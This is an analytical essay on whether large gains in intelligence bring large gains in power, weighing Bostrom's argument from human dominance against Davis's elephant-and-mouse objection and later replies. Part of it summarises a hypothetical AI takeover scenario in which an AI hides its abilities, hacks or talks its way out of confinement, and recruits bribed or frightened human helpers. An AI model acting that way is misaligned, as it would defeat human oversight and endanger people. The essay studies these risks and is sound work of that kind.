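# Does a large gain in intelligence bring a correspondingly large gain in power?

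## Bostrom's argument that greater intelligence brings greater power

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much power a machine would gain by becoming far more intelligent than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that it could gain a great deal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he attributed humanity's command of the Earth to a modest improvement in its brains, and inferred that a machine far more intelligent than humans could gain a similar advantage over them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the much larger growth of brains before humans appeared had brought no such power, and asked whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. Warnings that advanced AI could overpower humanity depend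 on who is right, because a machine would need power as well as intelligence to do so.

### Intelligence, power and superintelligence

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems, predict and plan across many kinds of task. Bostrom defines it similarly in the book, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Five years earlier, his short essay of the same title, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), also counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence. In the book he excludes wisdom, and imagines an organisation that can invent almost any technology but still gets a few of the most important questions wrong, with ruinous results. The narrower meaning suits the question about power better because it leaves open whether a very intelligent agent is also sensible.

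Power is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, including against resistance. A person can have much of either intelligence or power and little of the other, as with a brilliant mathematician in a prison cell or the dull heir to an absolute monarchy. Resistance matters because, as Bostrom notes, an agent's ability to shape the future depends partly on its own faculties and resources and partly on how these compare with those of agents who want something else.

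A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence.

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed, a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.
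- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing system. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times the present population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.
- Quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter, by a margin at least as wide as the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins.

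Any of the three could eventually build the other two, so Bostrom treats them as equivalent in the long run. They differ in what they can do directly. Speed helps most with long sequences of steps, numbers help most with work that divides into independent parts, and quality helps with problems that no group of ordinary minds could solve, however large. To a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one, physical events would seem extremely slow, so Bostrom expects it to prefer digital work. The power it gains will then depend on how much of what it wants can be done digitally.

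### The argument from human dominance

"Intelligence is a big deal", Bostrom began his 2009 essay, which he wrote for the online magazine *Edge* in answer to the question of what would change everything. He went on to call human brain power arguably the main factor limiting the speed at which civilisation develops. The book's preface and the opening of its sixth chapter contain the fuller version. Bostrom does not number his premises, but the reasoning runs like this:

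1. Humans dominate the Earth.
2. Their muscles, teeth and claws do not explain this, since other animals have better ones.
3. A slight expansion of their mental faculties does explain it, because it lets humans transmit culture efficiently, so that knowledge and technology accumulate from one generation to the next.
4. Machines could come to exceed humans in intelligence by more than humans exceed the other apes.
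5. Such machines could therefore gain an advantage over humans comparable to the advantage humans have over apes.

The preface puts the conclusion in terms of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Bostrom bases the first premise's claim that humans "dominate" on their use of land and plants and on how widely they live. He does not base it on weight, and an endnote puts humans' total dry mass at about 100 billion kilograms, compared with 300 billion to 3,000 billion for ants. Croplands and pastures cover about 35% of ice-free land. On one typical estimate, humans take 24% of what the planet's plants produce, though published figures run from 3% to over 50%, depending on what is counted. Humans also live across a wider range than any other animal species. These measures show humans' effect on the planet, which is broader than their power to bring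 about outcomes they choose, because it includes effects nobody chose, such as climate change. But humans did choose to develop nuclear weapons, vaccines and space flight, and no ape has anything comparable, so the premise seems safe.

The premise about muscles and claws is nearly as safe, though Bostrom himself supplies one qualification. His list of what changed between our common ancestor with the great apes and *Homo sapiens* puts upright posture and opposable thumbs before the brain. He calls the changes in the brain the crucial ones, and he is probably right. But a human mind in a dolphin's body would have built very little, so human intelligence brought power partly because humans had bodies that could act on it.

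The argument depends most on its third premise, especially the word "slight". Bostrom repeatedly describes the difference between humans and apes as small: the changes in the brain were "relatively minor", the advantage in general intelligence was "modest", and the set of faculties was only "slightly expanded". If a small difference in intelligence produced an enormous difference in power, a large one might produce an even greater difference in power. The same history would be much less alarming if the difference in intelligence between humans and apes had been huge.

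Bostrom attributes the human advantage to particular features of brain architecture, not to brain size alone. Elephants and whales, he says, probably have more raw computing power in their heads than people do. He gives language as an example. Without the mental equipment for complex language, he argues, *Homo sapiens* might have remained one more species of ape "living in harmony with nature".

Human intelligence led to power slowly, through compounding growth. Early in human prehistory, by Bostrom's figures, productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and the modern world economy achieves it every ninety minutes. Because this account relies so much on culture, a reader may doubt that individual intelligence explains human power. One participant in *Superintelligence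 8*, a 2014 discussion in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked why general intelligence should be the main cause, rather than improvements specific to storing and communicating information.

Bostrom bases the fourth premise on the physical differences between computers and brains. He wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Machines may also have better architectures and learning algorithms, which he thought could matter more than speed. Machine minds can also be copied, which may be the most striking difference. A child spends two decades absorbing a fraction of what earlier generations knew, whereas a copy of a machine mind starts with everything the original had learned. If accumulated knowledge is what made humans powerful, machines could accumulate it without having to relearn it each generation.

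Bostrom then draws his conclusion by analogy from a single case. In the sixth chapter he argues that entities much more intelligent than humans could accumulate knowledge faster, invent technology faster and strategise more effectively. He adds, almost in passing, that humanity is far from the physical limits of technology. His argument depends on this headroom, the distance between the best that humans can now do and the best that anyone could do. Without it, humans would already be at the limits of technology, and a superintelligence could not get further than they had.

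Bostrom claims only that the history makes it "plausible" that a much more intelligent entity would be "potentially extremely powerful". This is a reasonable conclusion from one example, but it is much weaker than a law connecting intelligence with power.

### From the mouse to Einstein

To suggest how far above humans a machine could be, Bostrom borrows a picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence with the mouse far to the left, the chimpanzee some way along, and the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, with a lot of empty space to their right. People tend to imagine a scale that has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

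Yudkowsky uses this picture to explain why progress in AI might take people by surprise. An AI moving slowly up the scale past the mouse and the chimpanzee would seem dumb the whole way, because it could not hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. Then it would cross the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein in perhaps a month. Bostrom agrees that building a machine with the general intelligence of a village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. Davis, otherwise a critic, agrees that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny next to the gap between man and mouse, and calls the point "true and important". Davis denies only that the size of each gap tells us how long AI development will take to cross it. Researchers understand less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people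 share, because there have been so few Einsteins to study.

The empty line on the right of the picture matters for the question of power. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI might be smarter than humans in the way that an average human is smarter than a beetle or a worm, rather than in the way that a genius is smarter than an average human. The difference in intelligence between machine and human would then be far larger than the "slight" difference that made humans dominant on Earth.

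The line has no units, though. It shows a judgement about distances that nobody has measured. Bostrom acknowledges that a number would help little. If someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might be just a bundle of tricks for solving IQ tests.

A gap in intelligence also does not translate directly into a gap in power. Bostrom describes elsewhere in the book how the physicist Leó Szilárd, who wanted the United States to consider building an atomic bomb, persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt remained sceptical that the project would work even after it had reached full scale. Einstein contributed his famous name, but Roosevelt had the power to build the bomb because he could commit the country's industry to it. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's spacing can reply that Einstein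 was barely more intelligent than anyone in Washington, so we should not expect him to have had much more power. That reply is consistent, but it means that comparisons between people provide little evidence about the part of the scale where the argument needs it.

### The six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom lists strategically important tasks and asks what a system would gain by excelling at them, because no test score would establish what a superintelligence could do. He calls extreme skill at one of these tasks a cognitive superpower.

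| Superpower | The skill | What it would obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI and improving minds | Higher intelligence, and through it any skill the system lacks |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, and victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, changes in the policy of states and organisations |
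| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money, escape from a closed system, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies and routes to them | Weapons, surveillance, the means to settle space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth, and the influence, services and hardware that wealth buys |

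A system has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. An AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the superpower of economic productivity, because the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger.

A system that meets this definition is more or less guaranteed to be powerful, because it can outplan everybody else on Earth put together and overcome intelligent opposition while doing so. The harder part of the argument is showing that a gain in intelligence would take a system that far. The history of humans and apes is an imperfect guide, because apes never organised against humans and had none of the defences a machine could face, such as armies and computer security experts. A machine would have to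 surpass human beings together with everything they have built, including their other machines.

Bostrom thinks a system with one superpower could use it to gain the others. A system that was superhuman at AI programming could give itself the social skills it lacked, and one that was superhuman at strategy could manoeuvre its programmers into improving it. He sketches a takeover in four phases, setting aside why a machine would want one. Researchers first build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence but at first depends heavily on their help. At some point it becomes better at AI design than they are, and each improvement speeds the next until it has all six superpowers. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities, talking or hacking its way out of any confinement, and acquiring money, computers and human accomplices. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it either attacks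 humanity directly or builds on such a scale that it destroys the human habitat.

Yudkowsky gives the most concrete version of the preparation. The AI works out how to design proteins that do specific jobs, emails the DNA sequences for them to laboratories that make DNA to order, and finds one person who can be fooled, bribed or frightened into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Only the protein design and the later engineering require more than human ability. Bostrom concludes that the power of a superintelligence "resides in its brain, not its hands", since one person to do the physical work would probably be enough.

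Bostrom tells readers not to dwell on the details of the scenario. He argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so a human scenario gives only a lower limit on what it could achieve. It would not, he says, adopt a plan so stupid that present-day people can foresee its failure. A very intelligent planner will notice any flaw that its critics notice, but a good enough plan may not exist. Bostrom makes two concessions in his endnotes that belong in the main text. He grants part of this objection by allowing that the AI might rationally take a gamble with a high chance of failure if it had no better option. He also accepts that where design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments, the AI's advantage will depend on access to laboratory equipment.

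### How strong the claim has to be

People who say that intelligence brings power may mean any of three things:

- Intelligence *can* bring power: in some circumstances, a more intelligent agent gains control that a less intelligent one would not have gained.
- Intelligence *tends to* bring power: this happens in most of the circumstances that matter, though with exceptions and at varying rates.
- Intelligence *necessarily* brings power *in proportion*: every large gain in the one comes with an equally large gain in the other.

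Davis attributes the last of these to Bostrom. He reads the book as assuming that becoming much more intelligent must "necessarily" make an agent more powerful to a "correspondingly large" degree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply in February 2015. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* rejects this wording as either stronger than anything Bostrom claimed or, if "intelligence" just means a certain kind of power, trivial.

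The reply is correct about "necessarily", but Bostrom is less cautious elsewhere in the book than at the opening of the sixth chapter. He writes that the advantages of machines "will give them overwhelming superiority", and that a project in control of the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take control of the world. Here Bostrom is claiming that greater intelligence tends to bring much greater power, which is a much stronger claim than that it can.

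The idea of elasticity, which economists use for the way one quantity responds to another, makes it easier to see what is at stake. The elasticity of power with respect to intelligence is the percentage change in power that goes with a one per cent change in intelligence. If it stays constant, power grows as intelligence raised to that exponent:

- With an elasticity of 2, doubling intelligence multiplies power by 2² = 4.
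- With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling intelligence multiplies power by 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07, a gain of 7%.

There is no reason to expect power to grow in exact proportion to intelligence, which would require an elasticity of exactly 1 at every level. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post for the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, which is an elasticity of 1. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little faster than one, so the elasticity with respect to the number of people is close to zero. Even for this simple task, the elasticity depends on the form of superintelligence.

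The risk argument does not require power to rise in proportion to intelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar reconstruction of the book's reasoning, gives the relevant premise that a seed superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. This premise is about the level of power a system reaches, not the rate at which its power rises along the way. Even if power rose less than proportionally, a large gain in intelligence could be enough to reach that level.

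Suppose, purely for illustration, that a machine needs a hundred times the power of a capable human organisation in order to prevail over everyone who resists it. If the elasticity is 2, it needs ten times the intelligence. If the elasticity is 0.5, it needs ten thousand times. That sounds like a lot, but Bostrom's figure for the speed of artificial neurons is a millionfold, and a millionfold gain would be sufficient at any elasticity above one third. At 0.1, on the other hand, the machine would need 10^20 times the intelligence, and the argument would be in serious trouble. (The sum is generous to Bostrom. It counts a millionfold gain in speed as a millionfold gain in intelligence, and nobody knows the true exchange rate.)

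Bostrom's argument requires more than the claim that greater intelligence can bring greater power, but less than strict proportion between the two. A prisoner can become president, but that doesn't make it likely. In the reconstruction, Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence, and a default outcome cannot depend on luck or unusual circumstances. He therefore needs to show that intelligence tends to bring power, that it still does so above the human level, where no one has observed it, and that the resulting power is enough to overcome organised human resistance.

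Bostrom's argument also doesn't require omnipotence. Davis lists "virtual omnipotence" as a separate assumption of the book, but MIRI replies that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees while remaining limited in all sorts of important ways. This answers the charge of omnipotence, but it doesn't help show how much power a given gain in intelligence brings, because the argument started from the human advantage over chimpanzees.

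### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. Where Bostrom used muscles and teeth to illustrate the argument, they use a parable. Gods compete for dominion over the Earth, each sponsoring its own kind of creature, and some two million years ago the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods see only a feeble ape and cannot work out what they have missed. Much as Bostrom did, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could go far beyond the human brain, since transistors switch vastly faster than neurons fire and software can be copied at will. They compare modern people meeting such a machine to the Aztecs when European ships arrived,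 who had no way to foresee what the strangers' weapons would do.

The parable improves on the original by showing that an advantage in intelligence may stay invisible for a very long time before it brings any benefit. The definition is less helpful. If intelligence partly means steering the world successfully, then the premise already includes some of the power, and MIRI's own remark about triviality applies. The Aztec comparison also doesn't quite support the claim about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had better weapons, local allies and smallpox, so the case illustrates what a lead in technology can do, but not how quickly greater intelligence would produce one.

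Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected most to a related assumption, that AI will improve so abruptly that nobody has a chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Her objection is also relevant to power, because power is relative. Bostrom says the speed of the transition matters mainly because one project's system, if it improves fast enough, can surpass the rest of civilisation before anyone else catches up. If progress is gradual and several developers stay close together, each new system enters a world that already contains others nearly as capable, and it may hold no superpower, however intelligent it is by human standards.

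## Davis's objection: the elephant and the mouse

Davis reviewed *Superintelligence* in October 2014, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review the following year. He thought the early chapters were the best survey he had seen of the routes to superintelligence, but he found serious flaws in the rest. One was the assumption that a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He discussed this assumption in only three sentences.

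Bostrom says that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replies that this ignores the much larger increase that came before humans, which "had no such effect". Bostrom also says that the relation of a supercomputer to a human will be like that of a human to a mouse, rather than that of Einstein to the rest of us. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

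The point about earlier brains and the elephant question could each fail without the other, because the first concerns the course of evolution and the second concerns the relationship between two living animals. For example, elephants would still not be in charge of mice if biologists discovered that brains had hardly grown before humans.

### What Bostrom wrote

Davis gives no page for the comparison between man and mouse. The nearest passage is in the book's sixth chapter, where Bostrom makes the same contrast but with a beetle or a worm instead of a mouse. The mouse probably comes from Yudkowsky, who puts one on the scale of intelligence in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Davis discusses Yudkowsky's comparison one paragraph earlier and seems to have combined the two.

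The slip is harmless, since elephants have no more authority over beetles than over mice. Two other changes matter more. Davis has Bostrom saying what the relation "will be", but Bostrom writes only that his picture "might be closer to the mark". Davis also replaces Bostrom's comparison of how smart the two parties are with a human's relation to a mouse, which includes control as well as intelligence. His question works because an elephant seems to be more intelligent than a mouse without controlling it.

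The closest match to "correspondingly large" is in the publisher's description of the book. Oxford University Press writes that if machine brains surpass ours as ours surpass those of other animals, the machines "could become as powerful relative to us as we are to the other animals". This claim is about proportion, but it uses "could" where Davis uses "necessarily".

### Brains that grew without bringing power

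Spelled out, the argument from earlier brains has three premises:

1. Before humans appeared, brains grew in size and complexity by much more than they grew between apes and humans.
2. That earlier growth gave no species anything like human power.
3. Growth in the size and complexity of brains is growth in intelligence.
4. So large gains in intelligence have happened without correspondingly large gains in power.

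Davis leaves the third premise unstated, and he needs it, because the first two are about brains and the conclusion is about intelligence.

If all three premises are true, Davis has a counterexample to the claim that a large gain in intelligence *necessarily* brings a correspondingly large gain in power, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. It doesn't refute the claim that intelligence *can* bring power, which Davis accepts. He calls a general artificial intelligence "potentially dangerous", and he would accept rules that stopped AI research far short of the human level. Bostrom needs the claim that intelligence *tends to* bring power. A tendency allows exceptions, so a single one would do little to weaken his book's argument.

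He has more than one, though. Brains grew many times in many lines of descent, and only one of those lines ended in dominance over the planet. The argument is therefore better as a base rate, meaning the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases, than as a counterexample. Imagine that there have been fifty large increases in brain size and that one of them brought dominance. Someone who knew only this, and heard that a fifty-first was on its way, would put the chance of dominance at about 2%. (The fifty is invented. Nobody has an agreed way of counting such increases.)

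This calculation is unfair to Bostrom in one respect. At most one species can dominate the Earth at a time, so most large-brained species would not dominate it even if the most intelligent species always did. We should therefore expect a low rate of dominance among large-brained species whether or not intelligence brings power.

Davis's supporters can answer this by considering only the most intelligent species alive at each time. Before humans, there was presumably always such a species, and none of them gained anything like human control over the others. So for almost the whole history of animals, being the most intelligent species brought very little power. This is a more serious difficulty for Bostrom, because a superintelligence would likewise be the most intelligent being on Earth.

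Bostrom can reply that the older cases shouldn't count. If extra intelligence is of little use below a threshold that humans have crossed, a machine that starts above it has more in common with humans than with the first mammals. But that leaves him with a single case, which wasn't chosen at random. Only a species that had already gained this sort of power could write books about how it happened, so whoever asks the question will find at least one success, however rare successes are.

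Davis's history is most damaging to a passage in Bostrom's third chapter, where Bostrom says that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, as comparing the achievements of humans and other apes shows. He adds that machine intelligence will allow far greater changes, which "will probably have consequences that are even more profound". If Davis is right about the past, far greater changes than those between ape and human have already taken place, with much less profound consequences. In that case, we can't infer much from the size of a change alone. Bostrom would have to say which kinds of change bring power, and why engineers' changes will be of those kinds.

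### What the elephant lacks

The elephant question turns into an argument like this:

1. An elephant is mentally far ahead of a mouse.
2. Elephants have nothing like the power over mice that humans have.
3. A superintelligence might be ahead of humans in the way that an elephant is ahead of a mouse.
4. So it might be far ahead of humans and still have little power over them.

Since Davis only asks "what if", his third premise is a bare possibility. He offers no reason to think it likely.

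The lesson also depends on what the elephant is supposed to have more of. If it is brain size, the lesson is that a machine could have enormous computing power without being very intelligent. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's (2015) review of the book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio making a similar point. Bengio suspected that intelligence might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. He thought this could also explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge.

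Bengio's wall would stop machines from becoming superintelligent, but it has no bearing on how much power superintelligent machines would have. Davis discussed the elephant under the heading of power, so he presumably meant that an elephant really is more intelligent than a mouse but gains no dominion from it.

Bostrom has an answer to that in his definition of quality superintelligence, which requires a lead over humans at least as wide as the human lead over elephants. A machine that surpassed us only as much as elephants surpass mice would not qualify, unless that gap is as wide as the one between humans and elephants. This answer is legitimate, but it shifts the doubt from whether a superintelligence would be powerful to whether a machine that looks vastly superior on every test would meet the definition.

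Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on how brains grew. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) She writes that elephants "do not rule gnats" and don't obviously control the environment more than gnats do. This is one of her several examples of a much cleverer party failing to take control of a duller one.

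Whether one species can decide if another lives is a better test of power than whether it rules the other. One could object to Grace's example that elephants have never tried to rule gnats, but an elephant would presumably prefer not to be bitten, and it can do little about that except flap its ears and walk away. Humans don't give gnats orders either, but they can drain the marsh or spray it, and Bostrom includes insecticides in his list of what accumulated knowledge has made possible. Humans do fairly well on this test and elephants do badly, so Grace's example still works.

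Grace accepts that, other things being equal, intelligence helps an agent gather power and resources. But money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty help too, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh disadvantages in all of these. To make the point, she distinguishes two theories about two invented people, Charlotte and David. The first is that if Charlotte starts with more control than David, her share will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte starts with more intelligence, she will come out ahead even though David starts with more of everything else.

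Grace finds both theories questionable, and a machine takeover relies on the second. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI begins as its makers' property, with no money or legal rights, while humans hold everything else. The elephant and the gnat give Grace some support, since they show that a large mental advantage can persist for millions of years without leading to control. But elephants can't make long-term plans to take control, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the more intelligent party can.

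### A problem of measurement

Just before he introduces the elephant, Davis writes that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across animals, because we have "no useful measure or even definition of intelligence ...". If so, he can say that brains grew a great deal before humans, but not that intelligence did, and he loses the third premise of his argument from earlier brains. He also can't say how much more intelligent an elephant is than a mouse. Yet in the same paragraph he accepts Yudkowsky's spacing of the mouse, the village idiot and Einstein, which compares the sizes of two differences in intelligence, one of them between species.

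Davis could reasonably reply, although he doesn't, that he was using Bostrom's own measure to show what it implies. Bostrom reasons from small changes in the brain to large effects in the world, and anyone who reasons this way has to explain why larger changes in the brain had smaller effects.

Bostrom's yardstick is not very steady in any case. In his preface, humans have a "modest advantage in general intelligence". On the first page of the opening chapter, minor changes to the brain led to "a great leap in cognitive ability". The two descriptions have different implications for power:

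- If the leap in cognition was great, human history is a case of a great gain in intelligence bringing a great gain in power. Nothing follows about small gains having large effects. The earlier growth of brains may also have brought little power simply because it brought little intelligence.
- If the advantage was modest, a small gain had an enormous effect, which is much more alarming. But to call it modest Bostrom needs some way of comparing the intelligence of humans and apes, and Davis denies that anybody has one.

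Without a measure of intelligence, Davis loses his evidence that large gains in intelligence failed to bring power, and Bostrom loses his evidence that a small gain brought it. This is a bigger problem for Bostrom, because he is the one making a prediction.

In MIRI's reply to Davis, Rob Bensinger argues that a rough quantity can still be useful. He imagines a Sumerian merchant, 5,000 years ago, who notices that writing lets people store good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. The merchant predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. He has no unit for knowledge and lumps together many different things, but he has a better idea of the future than neighbours who expect nothing to change.

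This is a reasonable defence of predicting a direction. Most people would rank a chimpanzee above a goldfish without asking for a unit of measurement, and they could rank a future machine above a human in the same way. But Davis is objecting to the claim of a *correspondingly* large increase, and a ranking doesn't show how large an increase is. Bensinger also had the benefit of hindsight when he chose the merchant as his example.

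Machines are hard even to rank by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that discusses placing minds on a single line, uses the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. He describes narrow AI as matching or beating humans at particular functions, yet it sits below them on the line because it can do so few things. A mind's place on the line therefore depends on both how many things it can do and how well it does them. Two minds at the same point could have completely different abilities, and so could differ completely in what they could get done.

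### Whether Davis confused brain size with intelligence

*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an early response on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Davis "appears to confuse intelligence with brain size". This is half right. Davis does draw a conclusion about intelligence from evidence about brains without explaining how the two are linked. But he wrote of size *and complexity*, and he had just warned that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence, so he can hardly have thought they were the same thing. Bostrom makes the same unexplained jump when he infers the effects of machine intelligence from the volume and wiring of brains.

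The response then suggests, more usefully, that we stop arguing about the word "intelligence" and instead separate resources, such as hardware, speed, knowledge and algorithms, from abilities. It takes its list of abilities roughly from Bostrom's superpowers. We can then ask which resources produce which abilities, and which combinations of abilities would amount to a lot of power.

In these terms, an elephant has far more hardware than a mouse, but neither animal does technology research or could plan a campaign. Davis's question then becomes whether a machine could have vastly more hardware, speed and memory than people without a similar lead in strategy, persuasion or invention. Researchers can investigate this question by looking at actual machines, which they can't do with the original question.

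The list's one serious fault is that it counts money and physical manipulators among the resources that make up intelligence, so a person would become more intelligent just by getting richer. Anyone who wants to know whether intelligence brings power has to leave those two out, because they are already forms of power and including them assumes part of the answer.

### MIRI's replies

Bensinger called Davis's version of the claim trivial if "intelligence" just means a kind of power, and too strong otherwise. Yet he comes close to using the word in the sense that makes the claim trivial. In MIRI's reply, he suggests that "intelligence" is a suitable word for whatever power an agent has that doesn't come from its bodily strength or its particular surroundings.

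The elephant is not a counterexample under this definition, because if elephants can't get much more done than mice by thinking, they are not much more intelligent, however heavy their brains are. But the definition makes it as hard to show that machines will be more intelligent than humans as to show that they will be more powerful, and evidence about transistor speeds or test scores no longer settles either question. It also leaves out the environment, on which power in the ordinary sense depends a good deal. The mathematician in the prison cell has plenty of Bensinger's kind of power but little of the ordinary kind.

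He then argues that Davis has picked the wrong question. Bostrom's case, he says, doesn't turn on whether more intelligence always yields more power, and he puts five other questions in its place:

- whether the first superintelligence is likely to come from AI that improves itself
- how much of the improvement will come from skills, such as programming, that make further improvement easier
- whether the gains will speed up or keep stalling
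- whether they will spread to other abilities, such as strategy and persuasion
- how fast all this will happen

These are good questions about how a machine might become superintelligent, but none is about how much control it would have afterwards. A critic could accept Bensinger's preferred answers to all five and still wonder, with Davis, whether the resulting system would be like the elephant, much more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. Bensinger could say that Bostrom's superpowers guarantee control, but they do so by definition, which leaves open whether a given gain in ability would be enough to count as a superpower.

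Bensinger's best reply is that machines would differ from humans in ways that no two mammals differ from each other. Apart from any advantage in speed, engineers can edit software, copy it, share memories between copies and add new modules. Some of these advantages would also be hard for evolution to produce, so their absence from nature is little evidence that engineers can't produce them. He concludes that there is "no special reason" to expect the gap between machines and humans to resemble the gap between elephants and mice.

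He is right about that, and it makes the elephant comparison much weaker. But Bostrom's own comparison is much weaker too, because humans and apes are also mammals. If the differences between mammals are a poor guide to machines, we can't reject the elephant comparison and keep the gorilla one. That leaves the direct argument that copying, editing and speed would each let a machine do things that give it control. This argument may well succeed, but we can't use the history of the human species to support it.

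Bensinger also alters the objection when he restates it. In his paraphrase, elephants' larger brains "don't make them superintelligent relative to mice", and squirrels' speed gives them no decisive advantage over turtles, though Davis mentions neither squirrels nor turtles. More importantly, Davis was asking how much power an elephant gains from its superiority, and Bensinger turns this into a doubt about whether the elephant is superior in intelligence at all. The advantages of software answer the doubt about intelligence well, but only partly answer the one about power.

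### The charge of omnipotence

Davis bases his separate charge of "virtual omnipotence" on the book's scenarios, in which, he says, the machine can do essentially anything and easily outwits eight billion people united against it. Davis thinks Bostrom shows this belief most clearly when he describes the benefits to expect if all goes well. Bostrom expects that a friendly superintelligence would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and that as sole ruler of the world it would end war.

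That is a great deal of power, but Bostrom claims less in the passage Davis quotes than Davis's summary suggests. Bostrom says that the machine could take countermeasures against "most such hazards" and could at least stop the others from wiping out humanity, for instance by settling people in space. The machine would not be omnipotent, since it might be unable to prevent some disasters, such as a volcanic eruption.

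The Effective Altruism Forum response criticises Davis for never explaining why Bostrom is wrong here, and suggests a reason. No government or corporation has yet taken over the world, so there may be a limit to how much power any one system can acquire. Bostrom's answer is that human organisations become inefficient as they grow, because their members have their own aims and can't be relied on to keep secrets. The parts of an AI system might all share the same goal, in which case it would avoid one important limit on the size of organisations. But governments have also failed to take over the world because other governments stopped them, and an AI would still have rivals even if its parts shared a goal.

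Bensinger answers that a decisive advantage takes much less than omnipotence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lowers the requirement further. It suggests that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions "may suffice", because groups of people have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning.

*Superintelligence* itself contains a better illustration. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, yet it was nowhere near omnipotent. In 1946 it proposed to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. It could have tried to impose its will by force, but Bostrom calls the likely costs "almost unthinkably large".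 He adds that the costs would fall as the lead grew, until a country with a wide enough lead could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

How much power a takeover needs therefore depends on what the agent is willing to lose and how well its opponents resist. Davis is right that a machine would need something close to Bostrom's button to win easily and without risk. A machine that would accept heavy losses, or a good chance of failure, could make the attempt with much less power. It might also face weaker opposition than Davis supposes, because the whole of humanity has never united against a threat.

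## What brain size and the fossil record show

Davis gave no figures for the "much larger increase" in brains before humans appeared, and Bostrom gave none for the small increase that he says made humans dominant. Biologists have weighed enough brains and counted enough brain cells to roughly check both claims.

### Five brains

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. Large animals tend to have large brains, so biologists long preferred the encephalization quotient (EQ) to raw brain mass. EQ is a species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of its body size. In the classic formula, the expected mass in grams is 0.12 times the body mass in grams raised to the power of two thirds. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 g and an actual brain mass of about 4,600 g, so its EQ is 1.3. A human has an expected brain mass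 of less than 200 g and an EQ of about 7.

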